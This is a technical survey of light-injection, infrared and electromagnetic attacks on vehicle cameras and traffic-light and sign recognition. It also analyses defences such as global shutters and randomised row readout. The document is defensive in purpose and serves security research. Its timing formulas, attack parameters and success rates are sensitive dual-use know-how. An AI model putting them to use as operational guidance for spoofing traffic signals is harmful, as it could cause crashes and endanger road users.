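# Defending vehicle cameras against injected light and false colour

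## How false light gets into a camera image and what it has done in tests

Cars that assist their drivers or drive themselves use cameras for information that only a colour image carries, such as whether a traffic light is red or green. Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) cannot supply it. Light injection exploits this dependence by shining light onto a scene or into a camera's lens so that the camera records something false, without the attacker touching the vehicle or its software. A strong steady beam blinds the camera, but light that flashes at the right rate can add a band of false colour across one part of the image and leave the rest almost intact.

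Blinding is a form of denial of service that leaves a system unable to see. Spoofing makes it detect something specific and false, such as a green light where the real one is red. Researchers have shown both on real cameras, mostly on rooftops, closed roads and laboratory benches. They have proposed four kinds of defence: changing how the sensor captures an image, checking the finished frame for traces of tampering, training the recognition software to cope with tampering, and comparing the camera's output with other sensors, maps and earlier frames. How well any of these works depends on how a digital camera forms an image.

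### From light to a recognised object

The sensor behind the lens is a grid of photodiodes, one per pixel, and each builds up electric charge while light falls on it. Exposure time is how long each row of this grid collects light for one frame. A longer exposure gives a brighter image but blurs anything that moves. Auto-exposure software measures the scene and sets the exposure time roughly in inverse proportion to the available light. *They See Me Rollin'* (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021) reports outdoor tests of a surveillance camera, in which the exposure time was 32 microseconds on a sunny day and 200 microseconds on a cloudy one. Midday light exceeds 30,000 lux and sunset gives about 400, so by the same rule the exposure is at least 75 times as long at sunset as at noon.

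With a global shutter, all rows collect light at the same time. With a rolling shutter, the sensor exposes and reads its rows one after another, usually from top to bottom, so the bottom of the picture shows the scene slightly later than the top. The time between the start of one row's exposure and the start of the next is the row interval, which Köhler and colleagues estimated at 18.5 microseconds for the surveillance camera. Exposures normally last longer than that, so many rows collect light at once. The staggered timing makes fast objects look slanted and flickering lamps leave bands.

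Rolling shutters are common because they are cheap. CMOS sensors, the low-power type in phones and most vehicle cameras, usually have no memory to hold a whole frame's charge until readout, and adding it raises the price. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rolling Colors* that most vehicle cameras, including Tesla's, have rolling shutters, as does a camera that Baidu recommends for Apollo, its open driving platform.

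Photodiodes measure only brightness, so a camera gets colour from a Bayer filter, a mosaic of tiny colour filters on top of the sensor. Rows of red and green filters alternate with rows of green and blue ones. Each pixel records one colour, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. Each filter also lets through some light of the other colours. On one sensor whose response curves Yan and colleagues reproduce, green-filtered pixels register about 60% of green photons, and red and blue pixels register a few per cent. A beam of one pure colour will therefore tint the image if it is weak and turn it white if it is strong enough to saturate all three channels. Infrared light also passes through the colour filters, so most cameras have an additional filter to block it.

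The image signal processor turns these raw values into the image that recognition software receives. It subtracts a baseline, which the sensor measures on permanently covered pixels, and fills in the missing colours (demosaicing). It then adjusts white balance and contrast and reduces noise. Many processors also produce high dynamic range (HDR) images by combining measurements taken at different exposures or sensitivities, so that dark and bright areas both stay visible. Manufacturers keep much of this processing proprietary (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026, *Lights, Camera, Attack*). The processing can also spread a local disturbance. Yan and colleagues saw light on one part of an image cause the white-balance stage to recolour the rest.

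For traffic lights and signs, the software then has to detect the object in the image and recognise what it shows. Apollo uses a stored map to select the part of the image where a traffic light should be. A detector draws a box round each light, and a classifier scores the contents of the box for red, yellow, green and black. If no colour scores above a threshold, Apollo reports black, meaning uncertain. *Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two designs for sign recognition. A single network can find and name the sign in one step, which suits systems with few sign types, or a detector can crop the sign and a separate classifier can name it, which works better with hundreds of types.

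The split between detection and recognition makes spoofing harder, because the attacker has to disrupt recognition while leaving detection working. If the false light breaks detection as well, the result is denial of service, and a vehicle whose map shows a traffic light at that junction can detect that it is missing and slow down.

### How many rows one pulse touches

Suppose a light pulse begins at time s and lasts for a time P. Let R be the row interval and E the exposure time, so that row number i starts collecting light at i × R and stops at i × R + E. The row records some of the pulse if it starts before the pulse ends and stops after the pulse begins. In other words, its starting time must fall between s − E and s + P. That window is P + E long and a new row starts every R, which gives

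rows touched ≈ (pulse length + exposure time) / row interval

With a row interval of 18.5 microseconds and an exposure of 200 microseconds, a 50-microsecond pulse touches (200 + 50) / 18.5, or about 14 rows. With an exposure of 4 milliseconds, the same pulse touches (4,000 + 50) / 18.5, or about 219 rows. In an image with 1,080 visible rows, 14 rows form a thin line, while 219 cover about a fifth of the picture. Köhler and colleagues use an exact version of this calculation that counts whole rows and allows for the unknown offset between the pulse and the row clock, which changes the result by a row or two. In their tests, its predictions closely matched recordings from two cameras over a range of exposures and pulse lengths.

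Of the three quantities, the attacker controls only the pulse length, which hardly matters at long exposures. With the 4-millisecond exposure, even an infinitely short flash would touch 216 rows. At dusk, auto-exposure lengthens the exposure as the scene darkens, so the stripe mostly gets wider and does not necessarily get fainter against the scene. A long exposure affects separate flashes more, because each row adds up all the light that arrives during its exposure, which blends neighbouring flashes into one even tint.

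A colour stripe is a band of false colour caused by light that was on while only some rows were exposed. With a global shutter, the same pulse reaches every row equally, so it can only tint or blind the whole frame.

### Stripes from light aimed at the lens

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) sorts physical attacks on cameras by where the change happens: in the scene, in light that enters the imaging process during capture, or on the camera's front end, as when someone scratches the lens. Rolling-shutter attacks belong to the second group, and early versions sent light straight into the camera.

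Köhler and colleagues shone pulsed laser light at eight cameras. All seven with rolling shutters showed stripes, and the one with a global shutter did not. To measure the effect on object detection, they recorded stripe patterns with the surveillance camera in a nearly dark enclosure and overlaid them on about seven million frames from driving and surveillance videos. They then ran two detectors widely used at the time, the fast SSD and the slower Faster R-CNN, on the altered frames. At the cloudy-day exposure and the most damaging of four pulse rates, the stripes hid 82% of the objects SSD had found in the clean frames and 51% of those Faster R-CNN had found. The researchers counted an object as hidden if no box in the attacked frame overlapped its original box by more than half (measured as shared area divided by combined area), so some "hidden" objects may have been detected with a badly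 placed box.

These results come from simulations that overlaid real stripes on recorded scenes, so auto-exposure and autofocus could not react to the added light. The paper lists this among the limits of its evaluation. It also assumes that the attacker cannot see the camera's output. The stripes therefore land at arbitrary heights in the frame, and the attacker cannot choose which objects they hide.

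For their spoofing attack, Yan and colleagues wanted to put a stripe of one colour over the traffic light in the image, so that the detector would still find the light but the classifier would get its colour wrong. Injected light can only add to a pixel's value, so they modelled each colour channel as the original value plus the injected value, capped at 255. A green stripe therefore has to mislead the classifier while the red light is still in the image.

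In simulation, with the best brightness setting for each image, the attack made the software recognise 45 of 248 red lights as green (18.2%) and 86 of 250 green lights as red (34.4%). A stationary test then used real lasers, a real traffic light, five cameras and two recognition systems, Apollo's and one from a public traffic-light contest. The most vulnerable camera was an evaluation board with an automotive sensor that the paper links to Tesla vehicles. Averaged over both systems, 30% of red lights on that sensor were recognised as green and 86.25% of green lights as red. Across all five cameras, the averages were 20.53% and 44.95%. In a further 34.59% of attempts on red lights and 26.76% of those on green ones, the software failed to detect the traffic light.

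In one set of moving tests, the researchers put the laser inside the car, which removed the problem of aiming. Of 27 runs, 23 gave the wrong colour over consecutive frames, and in the best run the error lasted more than a second. In another set, a person at the roadside had to follow the car with the laser from 40 to 80 metres away. The light stayed on the lens in 77 of 88 runs, but the spoof succeeded in only 25, with 16 successes in 38 attempts to turn red into green and 9 in 50 attempts to turn green into red. In the stationary test, turning green into red had succeeded more often, and Yan and colleagues do not explain the reversal. It matters because a false green can send a car into cross traffic, which is more dangerous than a false red that strands it or stops it short.

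To see what a vehicle would do, the researchers replayed their best recordings as the colour of a virtual light in a driving simulator running Apollo. The simulated car began to brake or move within half a second of the change, and in some runs it crossed a red light and hit other traffic. They used only their best recordings, so the simulation doesn't show how often this would happen on a road.

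The work is now more than four years old, and its recognition models are older. Later papers have discussed it more than they have built on it. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) accepts that the attack fools recognition but lists the need to synchronise with the camera and track the car as drawbacks, and its own experiments use printed patches instead. *SoK* (2025), a systematic review of sensor attacks on automated vehicles, describes how a laser attack could lead to a traffic violation. In its account, the image distortion has to persist with little interruption before the planning software makes an error, so a wrong colour in scattered frames would not be enough. The runs of a second or more therefore matter more than the headline percentages, and a test that reported the length of every run on a current vehicle camera would be more informative than either.

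### Flickering light on signs

In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) built and tested GhostStripe, an attack explicitly designed to stay stable over many frames. A journal version followed in 2026. GhostStripe lights a traffic sign with coloured LEDs that flicker too fast for the human eye to notice, so the lighting looks ordinary to a passer-by, but a rolling-shutter camera records coloured stripes across the sign. Because the sign reflects the light towards every approaching camera, nobody has to keep a beam aimed at a moving one.

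Such stripes can move across the sign if the flicker and the camera's frame rate differ slightly, or as the sign grows and shifts in the image while the car approaches. GhostStripe corrects for both by matching the flicker to the frame rate and tracking the car's distance. In this version, the attacker cannot choose the height at which the stripes settle, or therefore which wrong answer the classifier gives. A targeted version adds a sensor on the camera's wiring that detects the start of each frame. Installing the sensor requires physical access to the vehicle, for instance during a repair.

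On a real road at about 10 km/h, with a stop sign and a one-millisecond exposure, the untargeted version caused misclassification in an average of 81.5% of frames when the attackers knew the classifier's internals, and 73.4% when they could only query it. The targeted version made the classifier read the stop sign as a "priority road" sign in 83.2% and 82.4% of frames respectively. The best single runs reached 94% for the untargeted version, counting only frames with the same wrong sign, and 97% for the targeted one. Random stripes had almost no effect. An earlier method that optimised the stripes but did not control their timing caused misclassification in 54.5% of frames, and the predicted class kept changing. A tracker that checks for consistency over about a second would probably catch these changing predictions but miss a wrong prediction that stays the same.

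The attack barely affected detection, and the boxes around the sign stayed almost where they belonged, which is what a spoofing attacker wants. Results varied considerably between signs. In a stationary test where the attackers could only query the classifier, the untargeted version never changed the reading of a "yield" sign, and the targeted version turned it into a "priority road" sign in only 10.1% of frames, perhaps because of the yield sign's unusual shape. The classifier was a small eight-layer network that Guo and colleagues had trained on a German set of sign images. It made no errors on the test signs without the attack, but a production system may behave differently. The researchers did not connect it to a car's controls. They say they knew of no public driving software that reacts to signs recognised on the road, so they could not test whether a wrong label leads to a wrong manoeuvre.

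### False light that needs no rolling shutter

Infrared attacks do not depend on row timing. Sato and colleagues shone an infrared laser on part of a traffic sign. People cannot see the light, but a camera without an infrared filter records a purple or magenta patch because the light passes through its red, green and blue filters alike. The attack counted as a success if the classifier assigned the sign to any wrong class. With the patch in the right place, it succeeded in up to 100% of indoor tests on stop signs and speed-limit signs. Outdoors, with a car moving at up to 13 km/h, the success rate was at least 80.5%. The patch covered between 7 and 17% of the sign. The attack worked against both recognition designs, one using a single network and the other using two.

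Later work has removed some of the restrictions. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes an attack meant to produce a specific wrong classification. It reports an average success rate above 90% at almost all of the tested camera positions, which represented cars in different lanes. The outdoor trials included passes at 10 and 30 km/h. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) criticises earlier infrared attacks for using fixed patterns or constant emission, and for often needing powerful lasers. It instead uses a fast-spinning infrared display, which lets an attacker change the pattern or switch it on only when needed.

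The number of vehicles vulnerable to this is uncertain. The patch would hardly appear on a camera with a good infrared filter, but some manufacturers leave the filter out to improve night vision. Sato and colleagues believe the Tesla Model 3's cameras lack one, though they say companies seldom publish such details.

Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks*, aimed a laser at the traffic light itself. Older signals have an incandescent bulb with a mirror behind it. Laser light that enters through the coloured lens scatters off the mirror and makes the lamp appear to be on. In a controlled test with a camera moving at 2.6 km/h, the attack made recognition software report red for every green light and green for 86% of the red ones. It worked from up to 25 metres away and did not require knowing the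 camera's timing or following a car.

That would make it the most practical way to fake a signal if the numbers carried over to a road, but there are reasons to doubt that they would. Walking pace is slow even for a car at a junction. The feasibility tests took place indoors in dim light, and the three recognition systems gave different results. Under visible laser light, Apollo's system classified red as green, while a model trained on American traffic lights continued to output "stop". *Fool the Stoplight* points out that the researchers tested only the classification of the light's state, so it is still unknown whether a detector would find the light. The researchers also did not test LED signals, which are gradually replacing incandescent ones.

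In both the infrared and traffic-light attacks, the false light is present on the sign or in the lamp for the whole exposure. A camera with a global shutter, or a sensor that reads its rows in random order, would record that light just as a rolling-shutter camera does, so neither would protect against these attacks. Domeke and colleagues used pulsed light against HDR imaging in a different way, making the separate exposures that form one HDR image inconsistent, which corrupts the combined picture.

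### Interference in the cable

Electromagnetic injection uses radio-frequency interference to corrupt pixel data in the sensor or its cable. The metal conductors between the sensor and the processor act as unintended antennas. This section includes the method because its results can look much like those of injected light, even though no false light reaches the lens. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, describe two kinds of damage. Some pixels change value, which leaves coloured specks, and, more seriously, whole rows can be lost on the way to the processor.

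A missing row produces false colour because the rows of the camera's Bayer filter alternate between red-green and green-blue. When one row drops out, the next takes its place, and the processor treats its green readings as red or blue. This creates strips of false colour across the frame. *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) credits this explanation to an earlier attack called GlitchHiker. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) used a more carefully tuned signal to produce rainbow-like strips and tested them against several object detectors. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which vision software's performance fell by more than half in some cases.

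Radio waves pass through many materials, so the attacker needs no line of sight and could disturb several cameras at once. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary shielding and compliance with interference standards do not rule the attack out, because those standards address accidental interference. In their laboratory tests, however, the antenna was 5 to 20 centimetres from the target, a small camera on a Raspberry Pi computer. A camera in a passing vehicle would be much harder to disturb, because it would be several metres away and behind a windscreen and its own housing. No result described here covers that case. Optical defences such as lens filters do not stop this attack, because it disturbs the camera's cable.

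### What limits an attacker

The tests differ in what the attacker has to get right, and the differences do not follow the success rates.

| Attack | Depends on a rolling shutter | Light must stay on a moving lens | Fastest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes that hide objects, Köhler and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Simulation on recorded video |
| Stripes on traffic lights, Yan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 20 km/h |
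| Flickering LEDs on signs, Guo and colleagues | Yes | No, but the flicker must follow the car's approach | 30 km/h |
| Infrared laser on signs, Sato and colleagues | No | No | 13 km/h |
| Laser into incandescent traffic lights, Bhupathiraju and colleagues | No | No | 2.6 km/h |

In attacks that use a rolling shutter, the hardest thing to know is when the camera begins a frame, because no one outside the vehicle can tell. If a traffic light fills 5% of the image height and a stripe fills 10%, the stripe covers the whole light only if its upper edge lands within a zone that is 5% of the image high, a chance of one in twenty. A stripe that repeats exactly at the frame rate stays where it first lands, while one that repeats at a slightly different rate drifts and eventually crosses the light. Yan and colleagues suggest that this crossing might last a few seconds, long enough to affect a car,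 but the attacker does not choose when it happens. A wider stripe is more likely to cover the light, and also more likely to disturb the detection of the traffic light and of everything else at the same height.

Each camera model also has its own frame rate, so the preparation does not transfer between cars. Domeke and colleagues compare classes of optical attack and list rolling-shutter attacks among those that require a profile of the specific camera. Only some rolling-shutter attacks also need exact synchronisation.

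Yan and colleagues kept the laser light on the lens throughout 77 runs, but the spoof worked in only about a third as many. They blame unsteady light from manual aiming and expect automatic tracking to do better. That is plausible, given the 23 successes in 27 runs with the laser inside the car, but no one in these studies has shown such an improvement from the roadside. An attack on a sign or a traffic light avoids the problem because its target stands still. However, GhostStripe, one such attack, adapts its flicker to one approaching car and cannot target two in different lanes at once.

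Bright daylight makes any added light less effective. Guo and colleagues raised the ambient light on a scale model of a road and found that the attack succeeded less often as that light overwhelmed the LEDs. They conclude that an attacker would have to avoid signs in direct sunshine, which can exceed 100,000 lux. Their outdoor tests took place during ordinary daytime hours under partly cloudy skies, so daylight limits when the attack can work but is not a general protection. Similarly, Köhler and colleagues say that in bright scenes the camera may not collect enough light from short pulses for a stripe to show.

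Darkness removes that obstacle, but the exposure time can still limit the attack. On the same scale model, GhostStripe's targeted version worked over the whole range of distances at exposures of 1/750 of a second and shorter. At 1/500 it worked only when the sign was nearer than the equivalent of 17.5 metres, and at 1/250 it never produced the chosen sign. The camera's row interval was 30 microseconds, so by the rows-touched formula an exposure of 1/250 of a second blurs each flash over about 133 rows. A sign 75 centimetres high at 20 metres fills only about 150 rows with that camera and lens, too few for a pattern of separate stripes. At 1/1000 of a second the blur is 33 rows, so the stripes stay separate.

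Guo and colleagues answer that vehicles generally need exposures shorter than 1/500 of a second to avoid motion blur. That is a fair reply in daylight, but auto-exposure lengthens exposures at night. A single broad stripe tolerates a long exposure better than a fine pattern does because it only has to cover the traffic light, but the exposure time limits how narrow the stripe can be. At the 4-millisecond exposure worked out above, the narrowest possible stripe already covers a fifth of the picture, and Yan and colleagues found that wide stripes sharply reduce the detector's confidence that a traffic light is there. Spoofing attempts after dark are therefore more likely to end in denial of service.

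## Changing how the sensor reads its rows

A colour stripe can form only because rows that collect light at nearly the same time are also next to each other in the picture. A global shutter removes the timing differences by exposing all rows at once. If neighbouring rows were instead exposed at unrelated times, a pulse would reach rows scattered over the whole frame and could not form a band across a traffic light.

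The strongest argument for fixing the sensor is that software defences have to cope with stripes of any colour, width and brightness, including patterns nobody has thought of yet. If the sensor cannot record stripes, there is no need to detect them, and so no risk of false alarms. This protects lane and pedestrian detection as well as traffic light recognition. Köhler and colleagues conclude that only a hardware change can prevent the attack entirely.

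Researchers have also suggested two changes to the rolling shutter that are cheaper than a global shutter. The sensor could read its rows in a random order, so that when a row is read no longer depends on its position. Or it could keep the usual order but start each frame at a random row, so that an attacker cannot hold a stripe in one place.

### Exposing all rows at once

A global-shutter chip still reads its pixels in sequence, so it has to store each pixel's charge until that pixel is read. In a CCD, an older and usually more expensive type of sensor, the registers that carry charge off the chip also store it. A CMOS sensor needs an extra storage element in every pixel.

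The experimental evidence for this defence comes from one camera, a global-shutter CCD model with 960 rows running at 25 frames per second, on which Köhler and colleagues could not produce stripes. The result agrees with theory, but no one in these studies has repeated the test on a CMOS global shutter of the kind a carmaker would buy. The difference could matter because a little light leaks into the storage elements while they hold charge for readout, and the rows read last hold it longest. A very bright pulse during readout might therefore leave a trace only on the rows not yet read. Designers keep this leak small, so an attacker would probably need much more light than for an ordinary stripe.

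A buyer also has to check what "global" refers to in a data sheet. Some rolling-shutter chips offer global reset release, a mode in which all rows start collecting light together but stop one after another as the chip reads them. *Single-shot HDR using conventional image sensor shutter functions and optical randomization* (2025) uses this mode for HDR imaging because it gives different rows different exposure times. Global reset release would not stop the attack, because if a pulse arrived halfway through readout, the top half of the picture would already be finished and only the bottom half would record the false colour.

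Even a true global shutter does not keep light out of the lens, so an attacker can still blind the camera or tint the whole frame. Both are easier than producing a stripe, because the attacker does not need to know the row interval or when a frame begins.

A whole-frame tint is a poor way to fake a traffic light. Yan and colleagues treat it as a stripe covering the picture's full height, and wide stripes tend to stop the detector from finding the traffic light. They also expect false colour on cars and lanes to trigger alarms that could disable self-driving. Blinding is also conspicuous. When Köhler and colleagues compared successive frames with standard image-similarity measures, simulated blinding stood out almost every time, while stripes often looked like ordinary changes in the scene. A faint, even tint might avoid both problems, but neither group tested whether it could change the apparent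 colour of a light.

Even with a global shutter, pulsed light can make the exposures of an HDR image inconsistent if the camera takes them one after another. Electromagnetic injection can also corrupt rows on their way to the processor, because a global-shutter chip still sends its data in sequence.

### Price, noise and supply

Carmakers can already buy global-shutter sensors, but mainly for the cabin. In October 2025, the sensor company OMNIVISION (2025) announced the OX05C, which it called the industry's first and only 5-megapixel global-shutter HDR sensor of its type for monitoring drivers and passengers. Samples were available immediately, and the company planned mass production for 2026. Vision Systems Design's *Automotive Image Sensor Launched* (2023) reported an earlier 2.5-megapixel model for the same use, and Electronics For You's *1.5MP Global Shutter Sensor For Automotives* describes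 a 1.5-megapixel one as cost-effective. OMNIVISION also advertises a limited form of this defence, saying that the OX05C, unlike rolling-shutter HDR sensors, avoids interference from other infrared sources in the cabin.

On the same day, OMNIVISION introduced the OX08D20, an 8-megapixel sensor for the exterior cameras used in driver assistance and autonomous driving. The company promoted it mainly for better performance in low light. According to Telematics Wire, it also has a new capture scheme that reduces motion blur and supports a cybersecurity standard for camera data. Such a standard can protect pixel values after the sensor has measured them, but it cannot be used to check whether the light was genuine. In these announcements, OMNIVISION advertises a global shutter only for the cabin parts.

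The demands on an exterior camera help to explain the split. onsemi, another sensor maker, says that automotive sensors need a dynamic range of more than 140 decibels and must cope with flickering LEDs and chip temperatures of up to 125 °C. On the scale that sensor makers use, 140 decibels is a ratio of ten million to one between the brightest and darkest measurable light. TechInsights' *Automotive Image Sensors Walk the Tight Rope* (2026) says that higher resolution tends to shrink the pixels and worsen low-light performance. A storage element also takes up space in the pixel, and storing the charge can add noise.

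A global shutter is the best understood of the three designs and the only one on sale, but it is hard to tell from public sources what a carmaker would pay for it or how much night vision a current front camera would lose. OMNIVISION's announcement of the OX05C gives neither a price nor a noise figure, and carmakers generally negotiate component prices in private.

### Reading the rows in random order

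Suppose a sensor has 1,080 rows, a pulse touches 60 of them, and a traffic light is 40 rows tall in the image. In the normal order, a well-placed pulse covers all 40 rows of the light. In a random order, the pulse still touches 60 rows, but they can lie anywhere in the picture. Each row of the light has a 60 in 1,080 chance of recording the pulse, so the expected number is

40 × 60 / 1,080 ≈ 2.2 rows

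The number of the light's rows that the pulse touches varies from frame to frame. It is zero in about 10% of frames and five or fewer in about 98%.

A brighter laser cannot make up for this, because a pixel's value cannot rise above 255. Even if the affected rows went from 0 to 255 in one colour, the average over the whole light would rise by only about 14 (255 × 2.2 / 40). To reach half of the light's rows, the attacker has to hit half the rows in the frame (540). The attack then affects everything in view, much as it would with a global shutter.

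Long exposures weaken the protection that random row order gives. By the rows-touched formula, even the shortest flash reaches a share of the rows equal to the exposure time divided by the time the sensor takes to read a frame. If that time is a thirtieth of a second, a flash during a 4-millisecond exposure touches at least 12% of the rows, or about five of the 40 rows the light covers. A 17-millisecond exposure, plausible only in the dark, raises the share to half. Random order therefore works best in daylight, when short exposures also give an attacker the sharpest stripes.

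The direct evidence for random row order is a pair of pictures from Yan and colleagues, who simulated the change and showed an attacked image before and after it. The solid stripe in the first image becomes thin lines spread over the second, and they conclude that this makes the attack ineffective. They do not report, in the paper or its appendix, running the traffic-light detector or classifier on the shuffled image. They also recommend random order in their conference slides, along with a global shutter, and again show only pictures.

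For spoofing, the conclusion is probably right, since two false rows in 40 leave most of the red lamp visible. It is less certain for denial of service. In simulations by Köhler and colleagues, the same amount of laser light hid more objects when divided among many thin stripes than among a few thick ones, and the effect was strongest for small objects. Reading the rows in random order turns one thick stripe into dozens of thin lines across the frame. These lines might disturb detection more than the original stripe, although software should find it easier to filter out single false rows between clean ones. Running a detector on shuffled frames would show which effect is larger.

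Shuffling also leaves the total amount of false light unchanged, so automatic functions that respond to a frame's average colour or brightness, such as white balance and auto-exposure, would react to the scattered light much as they do to a stripe.

### What happens to moving objects

The main drawback of a random order is that it makes the vertical edges of moving objects, such as the side of a car, look jagged. Suppose the sensor takes 30 frames per second and spends the whole frame period on readout, so that the row interval is about 31 microseconds. In the normal order, an object crossing the image at 500 pixels per second moves about 0.015 pixels between one row and the next, which no one would notice. In a random order, the sensor may read two neighbouring rows at opposite ends of the frame period, and the object can move up to 17 pixels in between. The average gap between neighbours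 is a third of the frame period, during which the object moves between 5 and 6 pixels.

That speed is quite ordinary. In a camera with 1,280 columns and a 70-degree field of view, like the evaluation board that Yan and colleagues attacked, a car crossing about 18 metres ahead at 35 km/h moves at roughly 500 pixels per second. A traffic light 4 metres higher than the camera moves far less, shifting by about 2 pixels over a whole frame when the vehicle is 30 metres away and approaching at 50 km/h. Random row order would therefore do the least damage to the image of the traffic light, which it is meant to protect, and the most to that of crossing traffic, which matters just as much at a junction.

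Colour makes the problem worse because the processor has to combine neighbouring rows of the Bayer mosaic to give any pixel its full colour. If those rows show a moving object in different places, the object gets false colour along its edges even without an attack. The same interpolation also smears each row hit by a pulse into the rows above and below it. A safer design would put the rows back in place and correct for motion before interpolating, but that takes more computation and can fail on complicated scenes.

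Two studies from photography suggest how well such a correction might work. In *Coded Rolling Shutter Photography*, Gu, Hitomi and colleagues (2010) proposed a sensor with a programmable row order for capturing fast motion and HDR images. They tried to reconstruct a moving scene from a single picture taken with random exposure patterns. In simulation, the method removed the slant that a rolling shutter gives to moving objects, but left many fine artefacts, especially around strong vertical edges like those of poles, door frames and traffic light housings.

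Vera, Guzmán and Díaz (2022), in *Shuffled rolling shutter for snapshot temporal imaging*, went further and shuffled individual pixels, so that the sensor would read a different row in each column at any one moment. A light pulse would then leave scattered dots instead of lines. They expected new distortions in moving scenes, but showed that software could use the shuffled timing to recover a short video from one picture (32 frames of 256 by 256 pixels in their simulations).

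Vera and colleagues' best-known tool for this, a neural network, is poorly suited to security. It could not adapt to an arbitrary shuffling pattern, so they trained a separate network for each of the two patterns they compared. They intended to wire one fixed pattern into the chip, but a defence needs a pattern that changes with every frame, so such a network would get an unfamiliar one each time.

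A compromise is to shuffle rows only within blocks. Neighbouring rows in a block of B rows are then read at most B − 1 row intervals apart, which limits the distortion. However, protection shrinks in proportion to the block size. If a 60-row pulse falls entirely within the block that contains the 40-row traffic light, it hits about 40 × 60 / B of the light's rows.

| Rows in each block | Rows of the light touched, out of 40 | Largest shift between neighbours in a block, at 500 pixels per second |
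|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0.9 pixels |
| 120 | 20 | 1.8 pixels |
| 360 | about 7 | 5.5 pixels |
| 1,080 (whole frame) | about 2 | 17 pixels |

No block size gives both strong scattering and an almost undistorted picture. Blocks no larger than the pulse give no protection against a well-timed attack, because the pulse can fill the block. Even intermediate blocks, about a third of the frame, bend the edges of crossing cars by several pixels. Neighbouring rows on either side of a block boundary can shift by almost twice as much as the last column shows, except in the whole-frame case, which has no boundary.

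### Starting each frame at a random row

Yan and colleagues' other proposal changes the readout less. The sensor reads its rows in the normal order but starts each frame at a random row, continues to the bottom and then wraps round to the top. A pulse still produces a solid stripe, but the stripe moves to a new height in every frame.

With the same numbers as before, the 60-row stripe covers the whole 40-row light only if its upper edge lands in one of 21 positions (60 − 40 + 1). That is 21 of 1,080 possible positions, or 1.9% of frames. It covers at least half the light in 61 positions, or 5.6% of frames.

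A single wrong frame is unlikely to change what a vehicle does, so the number of wrong frames in a row matters more. If an attack succeeds on each frame independently with probability p, the chance that it succeeds on n given frames in a row is pⁿ. The first run of n successes takes an average of (1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p) × pⁿ) frames to complete. At 30 frames per second, that gives the following average waits.

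| Consecutive frames | Average wait if the stripe must cover the whole light | Average wait if covering half is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 2 | 90 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 3 | 77 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 5 | about 140 days | 17 hours |

A car spends perhaps a minute at a traffic light, so the attacker could expect isolated wrong frames and occasionally two in a row. With an ordinary rolling shutter, by contrast, a synchronised stripe stays in place.

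An adaptive attacker could use a taller stripe. The stripe would have to be 579 rows tall, more than half the picture, to cover the light in half of all frames, and 1,011 rows tall to cover it in 90% of them. Even at 1,011 rows, only about 4% of one-second periods would be wrong in every frame. Software that takes a majority vote over recent frames would be easier to fool than software that requires all of them to agree, since the attacker would need only slightly more than half the frames. In either case, the stripe would be so tall that the detector might well miss the traffic light.

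These figures apply to one stripe and a small target. If a pattern repeats all the way down the frame, some part of it will cover a traffic sign wherever the frame begins. *Invisible Perturbations* (Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on image classifiers using flickering LEDs. It notes that a shift in the stripes can destroy their effect, and the team simulated such shifts when designing their patterns. A random starting row might still leave many signs misread, but with an answer that keeps changing, as happened with the untimed stripes that Guo and colleagues used for comparison. Guo and colleagues point out that an anomaly detector could notice such unstable answers and trigger a fail-safe.

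Random starting rows would, however, undermine Guo and colleagues' targeted attack. The attacker's sensor on the camera's power wire would still detect when each frame starts, but the attacker could no longer tell from this which row comes first.

This design slightly reduces image quality. Only one pair of neighbouring rows, where the frame begins and ends, is read almost a full frame period apart. A moving object that crosses this seam appears torn, by up to 17 pixels in the earlier example, and the tear moves to another height in the next frame. The rest of the picture looks like one from a normal rolling shutter. Yan and colleagues did not simulate this design, so the only evidence for it is arithmetic and others' observations of moving stripes. It deserves testing because it seems to offer the most protection for the least distortion.

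### Row circuits, memory and secret numbers

Either random design could be built with fairly simple circuits. Gu and colleagues describe a part of the chip called the address generator, which sends each row one signal to begin its exposure and another to end it and start readout. In a normal sensor, the generator is a simple shift register that steps from top to bottom. Replacing its logic allows other orders without any other hardware change. All rows share one set of readout circuits, so the chip can read only one row at a time, but it can use any order that gives each row its own time slot. A random order and a random starting row both do this.

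If the row order changes between frames, a row may be read last in one frame and first in the next, leaving it almost no time to collect light. The sensor therefore has to pause between frames for at least one exposure time. The pause is negligible for a 200-microsecond exposure, but a 17-millisecond exposure cuts the frame rate from 30 to 20 per second if readout already takes a thirtieth of a second. A faster chip avoids most of this loss. With a row interval of 18.5 microseconds, reading 1,080 rows takes 20 milliseconds, which leaves 13 milliseconds for the pause at 30 frames per second.

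Reading rows in random order requires more memory. An image signal processor that receives rows from top to bottom can fill in missing colours while holding only a few rows at a time. If the rows arrive shuffled, it has to wait for nearly the whole frame, which takes about 3.1 megabytes to store for an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with 12 bits each. This can be ordinary digital memory outside the pixels, so it should cost much less than the analogue storage of a global shutter. A network that analyses the complete image has to wait for the last row anyway, so the only added delay is the processing that would otherwise have overlapped with readout. A random starting row needs less rearrangement, since the frame arrives as two intact pieces.

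The order must also be unpredictable. Gu and colleagues describe two regular patterns: one reads every second row first, and the other reverses small groups of rows. An attacker who knew the pattern and when each frame started could time several flashes to match it. A random order that never changed would be harder to exploit, because exposures overlap. With a 200-microsecond exposure and a 31-microsecond row interval, even the shortest flash affects six or seven rows, most of which would lie outside the traffic light. But an attacker could study a fixed order on another camera of the same model.

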